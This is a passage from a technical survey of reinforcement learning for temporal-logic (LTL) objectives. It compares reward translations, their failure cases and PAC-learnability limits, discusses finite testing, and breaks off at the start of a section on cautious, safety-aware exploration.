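A learner that maximises reward therefore picks B and violates the formula in one run out of ten, although it could have avoided every violation.

Raising the discount factor does not help. It makes A's late start matter less, but in the long run A collects only 0.1 rewards per step, while B averages 0.9. As the discount factor approaches 1, V_A/V_B rises toward 1/9. The accepting frontier from the previous section does not help either, because this formula has a single accepting set.

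Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give a smaller example. A safe action leads to an accepting state at every second step. With probability α, a risky action leads to an accepting state at every step; otherwise it leads to a sink. Their values are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ). The paper states that the risky action has the higher value for any α above 1/2 and any γ, but by these expressions this is true only if α > 1/(1 + γ). With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, the safe action is worth 1.33 and the risky one 1.2. For discount factors near 1, the example still shows that earning the most reward can mean obeying the formula less often. Using a low discount factor doesn't solve the problem, since it favours whichever policy reaches its first reward soonest.

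*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) shows another way that rewards based on Rabin automata can fail. Omega-regular objectives are a class of requirements on infinite runs that includes everything LTL can express. In the paper's example, an agent starts in one corner of a 2 by 2 grid. It must eventually stay in one of the two neighbouring cells and must never enter the opposite corner. Each move takes it to one of its current cell's two neighbours at random, so it can be certain of satisfying the formula by moving once and staying where it lands. But the method of Sadigh and colleagues has a separate reward for each Rabin pair, and here each pair stands for one of the two goal cells. If the agent lands in the goal cell that its reward doesn't cover, it moves again and risks entering the forbidden corner. When both directions are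 equally likely, it satisfies the formula with probability 2/3.

### Automata that are good for MDPs

The repairs change the rewards or the discounting on the product MDP. At best, they find the policy with the highest acceptance probability in that MDP. This policy is guaranteed to satisfy the formula as often as possible only if its acceptance probability equals the highest satisfaction probability in the environment. The acceptance probability can never be higher, because every run that the automaton accepts satisfies the formula, but it can be lower if the automaton has to guess the outcomes of chance events, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

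An automaton is good for MDPs if the two maxima agree in every finite MDP. In 2018 Hahn and colleagues called limit-deterministic automata with this property "suitable". According to *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020), good-for-MDPs automata include the most common kind of LDBA. They also include good-for-games automata, which can resolve every guess from the past alone.

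### Ending the run at random

In the 2018 method of Hahn and colleagues, the reward does not depend on timing. At every accepting step, the run continues with probability ζ and otherwise jumps to an extra state t. Only reaching t is rewarded, without discounting, so a policy's value is its probability p(ζ) of ever reaching t.

A run that satisfies the formula has infinitely many accepting steps, and the chance of surviving all of them is ζ × ζ × ζ × … = 0. Such a run always reaches t. A failing run with k accepting steps reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). For a policy π with one fixed action in each product state, it follows that

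Pr(π ⊨ φ) ≤ p(ζ) ≤ Pr(π ⊨ φ) + (1 − ζ) m,

where m is the expected number of accepting steps before the run settles into a group of states that it never leaves. On a finite product, m is finite. There are also only finitely many policies of this kind, so there is a smallest gap δ between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. Once (1 − ζ) m is below δ for all of them, no inferior policy can overtake an optimal one.

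In the charger example, A reaches t with certainty and B reaches it with probability 0.9, whatever the value of ζ. More generally, if some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, maximizing reward produces such a policy for every ζ between 0 and 1, because only such policies reach t with certainty.

The choice of ζ still matters in practice. Hahn and colleagues built a model with two chains of states. One chain has accepting steps throughout but ends in a part with none, and the other has no accepting steps until it reaches a part where they recur forever. The second chain is better for every ζ, but with a low ζ, Q-learning rated the two as equally good after 20,000 episodes. The cause is numerical, since at ζ = 0.5 a failing run with 20 accepting steps misses t only about once in a million times. Q-learning distinguished the chains once ζ was close enough to 1.

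The paper also reports tests on 21 small models, the largest with 122 environment states, in which a model checker confirmed the learned probabilities. In 19 of them the highest satisfaction probability was 1, so any ζ was valid in theory. These tests provide little evidence about the harder case in which every policy sometimes fails.

The main drawback is delay. With ζ = 0.99, policy A needs 100 accepting steps on average to reach t, so it walks and charges for about 1,000 steps to earn one reward. The 2020 paper describes this delay as the weakness of the earlier scheme and proposes a different reward, equivalent to what it calls a "biased discount".

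### Two discount factors

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) keep the usual form of a discounted sum in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, but let the discount depend on the state:

- In an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γ_B and the discount factor is γ_B.
- In every other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ.

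Both factors approach 1, but γ must approach it much faster, so that (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0. By the theorem, a policy's value then tends to its satisfaction probability.

The idea of the proof is to bound what each kind of run can earn. A failing run with k accepting visits earns at most 1 − γ_Bᵏ, which vanishes as γ_B approaches 1. A run with an accepting visit every N steps earns roughly

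1 / (1 + (N − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)),

apart from a small loss before the first visit. The fraction in the denominator is the cost of waiting, and the condition on the two factors makes it disappear.

One way to meet the condition is to set 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)². The charger example then gives these values:

| γ_B | γ | Value of A | Value of B | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 | B |
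| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.92 | 0.90 | A |

Random ending favours A for every ζ. The two-factor method picks the wrong policy in the first row, even though A satisfies the formula with certainty. Longer waiting times in the environment require factors closer to 1, so a charger that switched on every hundredth step would need a γ even closer to 1.

### Discounting only when a reward arrives

The third repair removes the cost of waiting completely. The discount factor is γ after an accepting state and exactly 1 after any other. Voloshin and colleagues call this eventual discounting and write the value as

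V = E[ Σ Γᵢ · 1(accepting at step i) ],

where Γᵢ is γ raised to the number of accepting visits before step i. The first reward counts fully whether it comes at step 1 or step 20, the second counts for γ, the third for γ², and so on.

With γ = 0.9, policy A now has a value of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Policy B earns the same sum in 90% of runs and nothing in the rest, so its value is 9. These values rank the policies correctly, and their ratio equals that of the satisfaction probabilities.

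If ζ = γ, eventual discounting ranks policies in the same way as random ending. A run with k accepting visits earns 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives 1 − γᵏ, which is the probability that the run reaches t under random ending. However, eventual discounting rewards the agent at every accepting visit instead of once at the end.

Voloshin and colleagues bound the loss in satisfaction probability from maximising V by

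2 log(1/γ) × sup O,

where O is a policy's expected number of accepting visits on runs that fail. If O is at most 20, a discount factor of 0.999 costs at most about 4 percentage points. With γ = 0.9 the bound exceeds 1 and has no content.

The bound is also useless if O has no upper limit, which can happen when policies may randomise. For example, a policy might stay on an accepting state but move to a sink with probability ε at each step. It always fails eventually, after about 1/ε visits, and ε can be arbitrarily small. The bound becomes useful again if we compare only policies with a fixed action in each product state. Comparing only these is enough because each objective has a best policy of this kind.

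Rewards remain rare under this scheme, so the same paper adds a way to learn more from each run. Because the automaton is fully known, the learner can replay a recorded run as if the automaton had been in different states. The learner may then discover how to earn a reward from one automaton state by replaying a run that earned nothing from another.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hammond, Abate and colleagues, 2021) presents Almanac, an algorithm for several agents and several formulas that uses the same kind of discounting. The paper's proof includes an explicit condition on γ. For a single formula, let a be the probability that the better policy satisfies it, b the probability that the worse one does, and f the largest number of accepting visits on any failing run.

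1. Every satisfying run earns 1/(1 − γ), so the better policy is worth at least a/(1 − γ), even if its failing runs earn nothing.
2. The worse policy earns the same amount with probability b. With probability 1 − b it fails and earns at most (1 − γᶠ)/(1 − γ). Its value is therefore at most [b + (1 − b)(1 − γᶠ)]/(1 − γ).
3. The better policy wins for certain if a > b + (1 − b)(1 − γᶠ). The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − b)γᶠ.
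4. Rearranging gives γᶠ > (1 − a)/(1 − b), so γ must exceed the f-th root of (1 − a)/(1 − b).

The threshold depends heavily on how close the two policies are and on how long a failing run can look successful.

| Better and worse policy | f = 1 | f = 20 | f = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a = 0.95, b = 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.966 | 0.9993 |
| a = 0.901, b = 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9995 | 0.99999 |

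The condition fails, for example, when a = 0.95, b = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, and the worse policy's failing runs contain 20 accepting visits while the better policy's contain none. The better policy is then worth 9.5 and the worse policy 9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) × 10 ≈ 9.88, so maximizing reward selects the worse policy. At γ = 0.97, just above the threshold, the better policy has the higher value.

### When chance can postpone failure

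Hammond and colleagues define f as a maximum without showing that one exists, and it often does not when the agent repeatedly risks failure. For example, suppose a robot patrols past a ledge, ends each lap at a charger, and has a 5% chance of falling off on every lap. It will eventually fall, so its satisfaction probability is 0. But there is no upper limit on the number of laps it might complete first, so f is infinite. When its policy is compared with any other that also sometimes fails, no discount factor below 1 meets the condition as written.

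The conclusion survives if the average replaces the maximum. Let K be the number of accepting visits on a failing run of the worse policy. Since 1 − γᴷ is at most (1 − γ)K, it is enough that

1 − γ < (a − b) / ((1 − b) × E[K | the run fails]).

This expectation is finite on a finite product for any policy that always takes the same action in a given product state. The patrol robot completes 19 laps on average. The proof by Hahn and colleagues avoids this gap because it uses an expected number of accepting steps.

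The discount factor γ still has to be high enough. A second policy makes a single jump, which reaches a perfectly safe charging area with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails before the first charge. Its value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is 0.5 for every γ. The corresponding value for the patrol past the ledge is 1 − 0.05/(1 − 0.95γ), which is 0.66 at γ = 0.9 and 0.16 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, maximizing reward therefore selects the patrol over the jump, even though the patrol is certain to fail.

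### Loops without reward

Even when value is defined correctly, standard Q-learning can settle on wrong values if the discount factor is 1 between rewards. In an example adapted from Hammond and colleagues, a robot stands at the edge of a gap and has the formula `F target`. If it jumps, it lands on the target with probability 0.1 and otherwise falls into a pit. If it waits, nothing changes. Once it reaches the target, its automaton accepts at every step. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of jumping is 0.1 × 10 = 1. Waiting is also worth 1, because the robot can still jump later.

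Now suppose that early luck raises the estimate for jumping to 1.45. Each time the robot waits, the update is

Q(wait) ← (1 − μ) Q(wait) + μ max[ Q(wait), Q(jump) ].

With the paper's step sizes, five such updates raise Q(wait) from 0 to 1.036. Later experience brings Q(jump) back down to 1, but Q(wait) cannot fall because the maximum on the right-hand side of the update includes Q(wait) itself. The learned policy therefore waits forever, and its satisfaction probability is 0 instead of 0.1.

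The equation Q(wait) = max[Q(wait), Q(jump)] does not determine Q(wait), because any value that is at least Q(jump) satisfies it. Bozkurt and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all estimates start at 1 in an undiscounted problem where the values are probabilities, and Q-learning can never lower any of them. They therefore discount a little in non-accepting states too. With γ = 0.99 there, the equation becomes Q(wait) = 0.99 max[Q(wait), Q(jump)], and its only solution is Q(wait) = 0.99 Q(jump).

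Hammond and colleagues leave the discount at 1 and delay the update. The learner stores the states it passes through and leaves their estimates alone until it receives a reward or reaches a state whose estimated value is 0. If the reward comes k steps after state s_t, the update is

V(s_t) ← (1 − μ) V(s_t) + μ [ 1 + γ V(s_{t+k}) ].

Waiting at the gap no longer changes the estimate. A successful jump moves it towards 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and a fall moves it towards 0. At a success rate of 10%, these average to the correct value of 1. An estimate can still depend on itself through a later reward, but it is then multiplied by γ, so errors shrink with repeated updates.

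A drawback of the delayed update is that, unlike Q-learning, it is on-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the policy the agent is following. The convergence proof also assumes that the agent can get from any product state to any other under every policy. An automaton with a sink violates this assumption unless restarts between episodes count as moves.

Even when the learned values are correct, waiting at the gap and jumping have the same value, and a robot that always chooses to wait never reaches the target. Hahn and colleagues let their agent choose at random among all actions with the highest value, so it eventually jumps. Almanac learns a second value, with ordinary discounting, and uses it only to choose among policies that are equally good at satisfying the formulas. This also keeps the agent from delaying unnecessarily.

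### Settings that depend on an unknown environment

All three repairs have a parameter that must be close enough to 1, and how close depends on quantities the learner does not know.

| Repair | Parameter | What the safe range depends on | When some policy satisfies the formula with certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending | ζ | The gap between the best and next-best policy, and the number of accepting steps before failure | Any value works |
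| Two discount factors | γ_B and γ | The same quantities, and the waiting times between accepting visits | The values still matter |
| Discounting only on reward | γ | The same quantities as for random ending | Any value works |

The last column concerns the best policy in theory. As the two-chain experiment showed, a learner may still need a high value to find that policy in reasonable time.

No choice of rewards can remove this dependence. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) cite a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*: even for the simple task of reaching a target, no translation into discounted rewards preserves the optimal policy in general. This is compatible with the theorems above because a suitable ζ or γ exists for each environment, but any value a designer fixes beforehand will be too low for some environment.

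Short tasks can avoid this problem. If every episode has a fixed length and the agent receives 1 at the end for satisfying the formula and 0 otherwise, the expected undiscounted reward equals the probability of satisfying the formula. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) train agents with rewards for whole episodes. Successes are rare at first, so the method gives them exponentially larger weight. The framework also permits a reward that counts how often the agent completes the task. With that reward, a fast, risky policy could again outscore a slow, reliable one.

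### Average reward and learning in stages

Average reward per step has no discount factor to tune and seems to suit tasks that go on for ever, but it does not work with a reward of 1 for each accepting step. In the charger example, A then averages 0.1 and B averages 0.9. Hahn and colleagues point out that average reward does work if the agent receives 0 per step before reaching the extra state t and 1 per step for ever after. Its expected average reward then equals p(ζ), though ζ still has to be chosen.

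According to Palasamudram and colleagues, Le and colleagues were the first to prove, in 2024, that a learner can converge to the highest satisfaction probability for LTL in the limit. They translate the formula into an average-reward problem on the product MDP and solve a series of discounted problems whose discount factors approach 1. Nobody has to choose the right discount factor in advance, because the factors eventually exceed any threshold below 1. However, the method has no implementation, and the proof does not show when the learner will have found an optimal policy.

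*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) also addresses continuing tasks and describes their objectives with good-for-MDPs automata. Safety properties are awkward in such tasks because the robot doesn't get a new episode after a violation.

Palasamudram and colleagues estimate the transition probabilities directly instead of translating the formula into rewards. They treat the problem as one of reaching a target, since LTL objectives can be reduced to that form. In stage k, their algorithm assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it aims to find a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the optimum, with at most a 1/2ᵏ chance of error. It simulates the environment, builds a cautious partial model, and computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of reaching the target.

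The rarest transitions on the slippery bridge have a probability of 0.03, so the assumption is true from stage 6 onwards, where the guess is 1/64. If the best policy beats the next best by 0.001, the permitted error falls below that gap in stage 10, and from then on any policy that meets the target must be exactly optimal. The chances of error over all stages add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and the algorithm eventually returns only optimal policies.

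Loops are a problem here too, because in a group of non-target states where the agent could circle forever, the lower bound stays at 0 and the upper bound at 1. The algorithm solves this by merging each such group into a single state and keeping only the actions that lead out of it.

Palasamudram and colleagues consider the "regret-free" guarantee of a 2025 LTL algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues weaker than their own, because it allows a learner to return non-optimal policies infinitely often. This is a competitor's assessment, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to stop training and deploy the current policy. Their own method can run without advance knowledge of the rarest transition or the gap between policies, but then nobody can tell which stage is the last to return a bad policy.

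## What can be guaranteed after a finite amount of experience?

Convergence in the limit means that, with probability 1, the satisfaction probability of the nth policy approaches the highest possible value, p*, as n grows. This doesn't limit how bad the policy may be after any given number of steps, so a learner that is certain to converge may still have a poor policy at deployment.

A PAC guarantee (short for "probably approximately correct") comes with a number of steps. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and an acceptable chance of error δ. After N steps of experience, the algorithm must return a policy π such that

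P( Pr(π ⊨ φ) ≥ p* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The outer probability is over the randomness in training, and the inner one is over the randomness in running the finished policy. On the narrow bridge, p* is about 0.82. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99% of training runs must produce a robot that crosses safely with a probability of at least 0.77. N may depend on the formula, the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε and 1/δ, and in the usual definition it grows at most polynomially in all of these except the formula. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them.

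The guarantee is relative to p*. If even the best policy violates the formula in 90% of runs, a policy that violates it in 95% of runs is within a tolerance of 0.05.

For discounted rewards, both kinds of guarantee exist. With γ = 0.9, everything after step 100 contributes at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of the largest possible return, so events that are very rare in the first 100 steps have little effect on the return. LTL formulas have no such cut-off. For example, a violation of `G not unsafe` at step one billion counts as much as one at step 1.

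### Only formulas with a deadline

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that a PAC algorithm exists for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H labels of any run settle whether it holds. "Reach the target within 50 steps" is finitary. `F target` is not, because a run that has not reached the target may still do so later. `G not unsafe` is not finitary either, because a run that has been safe so far may still become unsafe. Patrols such as `G F charge` are also not finitary.

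Most of the result's assumptions make learning easier. The learner can try any action from any state as often as it likes, without having to travel there first, so the result does not depend on exploration being difficult. Its policy can use unlimited memory, and it always knows which of the finitely many states it is in. The two assumptions that make learning harder are that the same N must work for all transition probabilities and that success depends on the whole infinite run.

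The proof uses two nearly identical environments. Picture a robot in a room with two doors, which both jam most of the time. On each attempt, the chosen door opens with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. In one environment the left door leads to the target and the right door to a pit. In the other environment the doors are swapped. The argument for `F target` has four steps:

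1. In each environment, a robot that always tries the correct door reaches the target with probability 1.
2. For any policy, the satisfaction probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, because whichever door opens first is right in one environment and wrong in the other. A policy that tosses a coin scores 0.5 in both. If ε is below 0.5, no policy is near-optimal in both.
3. If no door opened during training, the data carry no information about which environment the robot is in. In at least one of the two, the learner then returns a bad policy with a probability of at least 1/2.
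4. The probability that no door opens in N attempts is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee therefore requires ½(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, this gives at least 22 attempts if p is 0.1, and about 2.3 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed N is enough.

The same two rooms work for `G not unsafe` if the pit is unsafe. Yang and colleagues cover every other formula without a deadline by showing that each one has a loop of labels with an exit. The formula is true (or false) if the loop repeats forever, and taking the exit reverses the outcome, however late the run takes it. They then label the room and what lies behind the doors to match.

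### One in a million

Suppose that a robot patrols two cells, and that each step has a probability of one in a million of dropping it into an unsafe cell. The probability that 100,000 steps pass without a drop is

(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

Nine out of ten such tests therefore record no violation. But a robot that repeats this patrol forever will eventually drop with probability 1, so the patrol's satisfaction probability for `G not unsafe` is 0. At one step per second, the chance of a violation reaches one half after about eight days. If another patrol never drops, p* is 1, but the learner usually has no reason in the data to prefer that patrol.

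Yang et al. also tested whether existing algorithms have this problem. They ran the methods of Sadigh et al., Hahn et al. and Bozkurt et al. on the two-door environment, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples, and counted how often each method returned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum. The number of samples needed for a 90% success rate rose steeply as p fell, and a second environment gave similar results. Someone who doesn't know p therefore can't tell from the sample count whether the learned policy is close to optimal.

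This worst-case theorem does not show that typical environments contain such transitions. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) point out that LTL learning works well in practice, even with continuous states. They suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible, but nobody has yet identified that structure in general.

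### Small errors in the model

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas. Their definition is more lenient about timing, since it lets the learner return up to N bad policies at any point in training. In their proof, the learner trains in an environment where two actions both look perfectly safe. If a PAC algorithm existed, more than half of its first 2N + 1 policies would have to be near-optimal for a variant in which the first action is slightly unsafe, and more than half for a variant in which the second is. At least one policy would then have to be near-optimal for both variants, which is impossible.

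They trace the difficulty to a lack of robustness: a tiny error in the transition probabilities can make the best policy worthless. In a version of their example, a robot stands on a ledge. In the real environment, waiting always keeps it there and jumping always lands it in an unsafe cell. The robot's model gives each of these outcomes a probability of 0.999999. In the model, a robot that waits forever eventually falls, whereas a jump reaches permanently safe ground once in a million times. The model's optimal policy is therefore to jump at once, which in reality always violates `G not unsafe`, while waiting always satisfies it.

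The opposite error is easier to make, because estimates based on observed frequencies assign unseen events a probability of zero. If the real ledge crumbles with a probability of one in a million per step but the model has no such transition, the robot waits because it calculates a satisfaction probability of 1. The true value is 0. If the only alternative is again a jump with a one-in-a-million chance of success, waiting still counts as near-optimal in the PAC sense. A tester who needs an absolute level of safety has to check it separately.

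Discounted rewards are robust to small changes in risk. With a reward of 1 for every safe step and γ = 0.99, waiting is worth 100 on a firm ledge and 99.99 on the crumbling one. Because safety formulas lack this robustness, translating one into discounted rewards and running a PAC algorithm for rewards does not give a PAC guarantee for the formula. Alur and colleagues consider translations that simulate the new problem one real step at a time without relying on the unknown probabilities. None of these can ensure that a policy close enough to optimal for the rewards is also near-optimal for a safety formula. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the discounted objectives from the previous section are PAC-learnable once their parameters are fixed. Even if they are right, the guarantee would apply only to the discounted score.

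### Setting a time limit

The positive half of Yang and colleagues' theorem provides one way to get a guarantee. They convert a finitary formula into a reward problem with fixed-length episodes, for which a PAC algorithm already existed. A time limit helps with the one-in-a-million drop because, over 1,000 steps, the drop reduces the satisfaction probability by at most 0.1 percentage points. A learner with ε = 0.01 therefore never needs to discover it.

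The drawback is that the designer has to choose the time limit, and the robot's objective doesn't cover what happens after it. A policy that is safe for 1,000 steps may steer the robot into a corridor where it is bound to violate the rule at step 1,001. Time limits are also clumsy to write in LTL. "Stay safe for 100 steps" becomes a conjunction of 100 terms, so researchers have designed more compact languages for such tasks.

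### Knowing which transitions are possible

The other approaches keep the infinite run and assume something about the environment. *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) assumes that the learner knows exactly which transitions can occur, but not their probabilities. In the room with two doors, the learner can then choose the correct door before its first attempt.

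The algorithm treats a state as known once it has estimated all its transitions accurately enough. It merges all unknown states into a single state that counts as success. The best policy in this optimistic model either performs well in reality or has a good chance of soon reaching an unknown state, where the robot learns something new. When every state is known, the algorithm returns a policy within 3ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ.

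The algorithm also needs a time horizon T long enough that the optimal policy's chance of having secured success within T steps is within ε of its chance of ever doing so. With doors that open once in a million attempts and ε = 0.01, T is about 4.6 million. The number of samples grows with T, so it is still large when success depends on a rare event.

The number of samples depends on the size of the automaton only through T, because the learner estimates the environment's transitions, which are the same for every automaton state. In an eight-state environment with ε = 0.01 and T = 15, the algorithm stopped after 274,968 steps. The policy it had computed at step 204,468 was already optimal.

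Fu and Topcu argue that the learner will have identified the possible transitions by the time all states are known, but a sufficiently rare transition can still be missing from the data. Alur and colleagues and later authors therefore say that the method must know the transition structure in advance.

### Knowing how long runs take to settle

Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, do not assume that the structure is known. Instead, their algorithm needs only one number, the ε-recurrence time T. For a fixed policy, T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered the group of states it will never leave and has visited each of them twice. The run's behaviour up to that point shows how it will behave forever. T must be large enough for every policy that fixes one action per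 product state, including bad policies.

Their algorithm, ω-PAC, uses the same kind of optimism as Fu and Topcu's. It treats every state-action pair with fewer than k samples as a sure success, computes the best policy, runs it for T steps and updates its counts. It stops when the policy can reach only well-sampled pairs within T steps. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the result is within 6ε of the optimum. For N states and K actions, the required number of samples per pair is

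k = ln(2NK/δ) × (NT)² / (2ε²), rounded up.

In the paper's grid example, a robot has to visit two cells repeatedly and avoid a trap. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. The formula gives k ≈ 71 million samples per state-action pair, so covering all 48 pairs would take about 3.4 billion samples. The implementation needed about 40 minutes. The theorem guarantees a policy within 30 percentage points of the optimum with 90% confidence. Every run that Perez and colleagues observed returned an optimal policy, and they suggest that k may be larger than necessary.

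The bound on the number of steps with a poor policy grows roughly with the cube of T, so a tenfold overestimate of T raises the bound about a thousandfold. T is hard to know because it depends on the transition probabilities that the learner is trying to find out.

### Knowing the rarest transition

A lower bound p_min on all non-zero transition probabilities also makes PAC learning possible. If an action can lead out of a region, it does so with probability at least p_min. The chance that n tries of such an action all stay inside the region is therefore at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, which is at most δ once n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min). For δ = 0.01, this requires 152 tries of an action on the slippery bridge, where p_min is 0.03, and 4.6 million if p_min is 0.000001.

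Brázdil and colleagues built a PAC algorithm on this assumption in 2014, and Ashok and colleagues built another in 2019. The later algorithm works within a time budget and returns a policy and the smallest ε it can prove. In the worst case, ε is 1 and the guarantee is trivial.

Perez and colleagues show how to turn p_min into a bound on the recurrence time:

T ≤ 2N × ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_minᴺ).

The bound assumes that a run has to take the least likely path through every state. In the paper's grid, p_min is 0.2 and the bound on T is about 22 billion steps, although the true value is 19. So algorithms that use p_min directly are a better choice for someone who knows only p_min.

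A programmer can read the bound p_min from a simulator's code. No amount of data can establish it for a physical robot, because the transitions that matter most have never occurred. The bound has to come from engineering knowledge, such as the failure rate of a brake.

### Optimal from some point on

The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, described in the previous section, replaces this knowledge with a guess that it halves at every stage. They define a stage K_opt from which the guess is right and the tolerance 1/2ᵏ is no larger than the gap between the best policy and the next best. They state that, with probability 1, only optimal policies appear after K_opt, but their proof supports a slightly weaker claim. Each stage k from K_opt onwards can still fail with a probability of up to 1/2ᵏ. If K_opt is 10, the chance of at least one failure from then on can be as high as 1/512.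 With probability 1 the failures eventually stop, but when they stop depends on chance and may be after K_opt.

The learner knows neither stage, but Palasamudram and colleagues bound the gap between policies from below by (2D)^(−2|A||S|) × 2^(−2|S|), where D is the largest common denominator that any action's transition probabilities require. For four states, two actions and probabilities in whole percentages, the safe stage is about 131, with a tolerance of 1/2¹³¹. No computer could run that many stages with the numbers of simulations the proof requires.

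In experiments, a modified version of the algorithm was much quicker. On nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the policies reached their final quality at stage 2 in the median case. In at least one benchmark, the best possible probability of reaching the target is 0, so every policy is optimal and the result is uninformative. On a benchmark about philosophers who share forks, the policy was optimal from stage 2, but the calculated upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16. Similarly, on a smaller scale, Fu and Topcu's learner had an optimal policy about 70,000 steps before it could stop.

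### After a given number of episodes

A tester can make claims about a robot's performance without a PAC algorithm by freezing the policy and running it in new, independent episodes under the conditions in which it will be used. Training episodes don't count, because they came from many different policies. If none of n test episodes contains a violation, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the probability of a violation per episode is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

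| Test episodes without a violation | Violation probability per episode is below | Chance of a violation in the next 1,000 episodes could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |

These figures hold for episodes of the tested length. If the task sometimes fails, as on the bridge, the tester estimates a success rate instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 18,445 episodes are enough to estimate the rate within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Perez and colleagues extend this estimate to infinite runs. If each episode lasts for the policy's ε-recurrence time, and the tester judges the episode by the states it keeps revisiting, the additional error is at most ε.

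None of these tests measures how far the policy is from the best one. Claiming that a policy is "within five points of the optimum" requires a PAC algorithm and the assumption its guarantee depends on, for example that no possible transition has a probability below 0.001. A report that makes this claim should state both.

With that condition, finite testing can support even a claim about "always". Suppose a robot patrols 20 safe cells and takes one fixed action in each. If the tester tries each action 7,598 times and the robot never leaves the 20 cells, we can be 99% confident that `G not unsafe` holds forever. Without the condition, the same 151,960 tries support only a claim about a limited number of steps.

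## How does a cautious learner stay safe while it explores?

The guarantees in the previous section apply to the policy that a learner returns and do not limit the damage the learner does while collecting data. In the 12-state grid of Perez and colleagues, the guarantee required about 71 million samples of every state-action pair. On the slippery bridge, those pairs include stepping over the edge, which may destroy a real robot the first time, although a simulator can restart after each fall.

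According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, whose paper on cautious reinforcement learning supplied the bridge example, most exploration methods rely on assumptions that avoid this problem. Some let the agent visit unsafe states during training, however catastrophic. Others assume the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can recover from any mistake.

The cautious learner imitates a trainee helicopter pilot, who lifts off slightly, lands again, and hovers a little longer each time. It tries only state-action pairs that it currently considers safe enough, a set called the safe padding. The padding starts small, because a fully trained pilot's manoeuvres would be too dangerous for a beginner, and grows with experience.

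### What the robot knows before its first step

The robot has two advantages over an ordinary Q-learner. It starts with a belief P_a about how its actions move it, which may be wrong, and it can read the labels of all cells within r_o steps. In the bridge experiment, r_o is 2. Under P_a, the robot always moves in the direction it chooses, but it actually slips 15% of the time.

The robot treats a cell in view as safe if the cell's label would not send the automaton from its current state into a sink. For `G not unsafe`, the safe cells are those not labelled "unsafe". For `(not unsafe) U target`, the rule excludes cells labelled "unsafe" only until the robot reaches the target.

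A cautious learner needs some advance knowledge. By the 3/n rule from the previous section, a robot would have to take a step about 300 times without falling before the data alone could show, with 95% confidence, that the risk of a fall is below 1%. On its first try, the robot has only the information its designer supplied.

### Learning from counts

As the robot moves, it updates its belief by counting. Ψ(s, a) is the number of times it has taken action a in cell s, and ψ(s, a, s′) is the number of times it then arrived in s′. The new estimate is

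P_a(s, a, s′) = ψ(s, a, s′) / Ψ(s, a).

Ψ starts at 1 to avoid division by zero, and the algorithm compensates by counting the first outcome twice. If the robot's first step forward succeeds, the estimated probability of success is 2/2, or 100%. If it slips to the left on the second try, the estimates become 2/3 for success and 1/3 for that slip. A single observation therefore replaces the prior belief about that action in that cell.

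The robot estimates risk by counting the outcomes it has seen in each cell, which makes the estimates unreliable for rare events. On a bridge one cell wide, a step forward ends in an unsafe cell 6% of the time. But the estimated risk of this step remains zero until the robot first falls, which takes about 17 tries on average. Because the counts are separate for each cell, a fall from one part of the bridge does not make the robot more careful on the next.

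### Looking a few steps ahead

Before each move, the robot estimates how likely each action is to lead to a violation soon. For a horizon of H steps, the calculation runs backwards:

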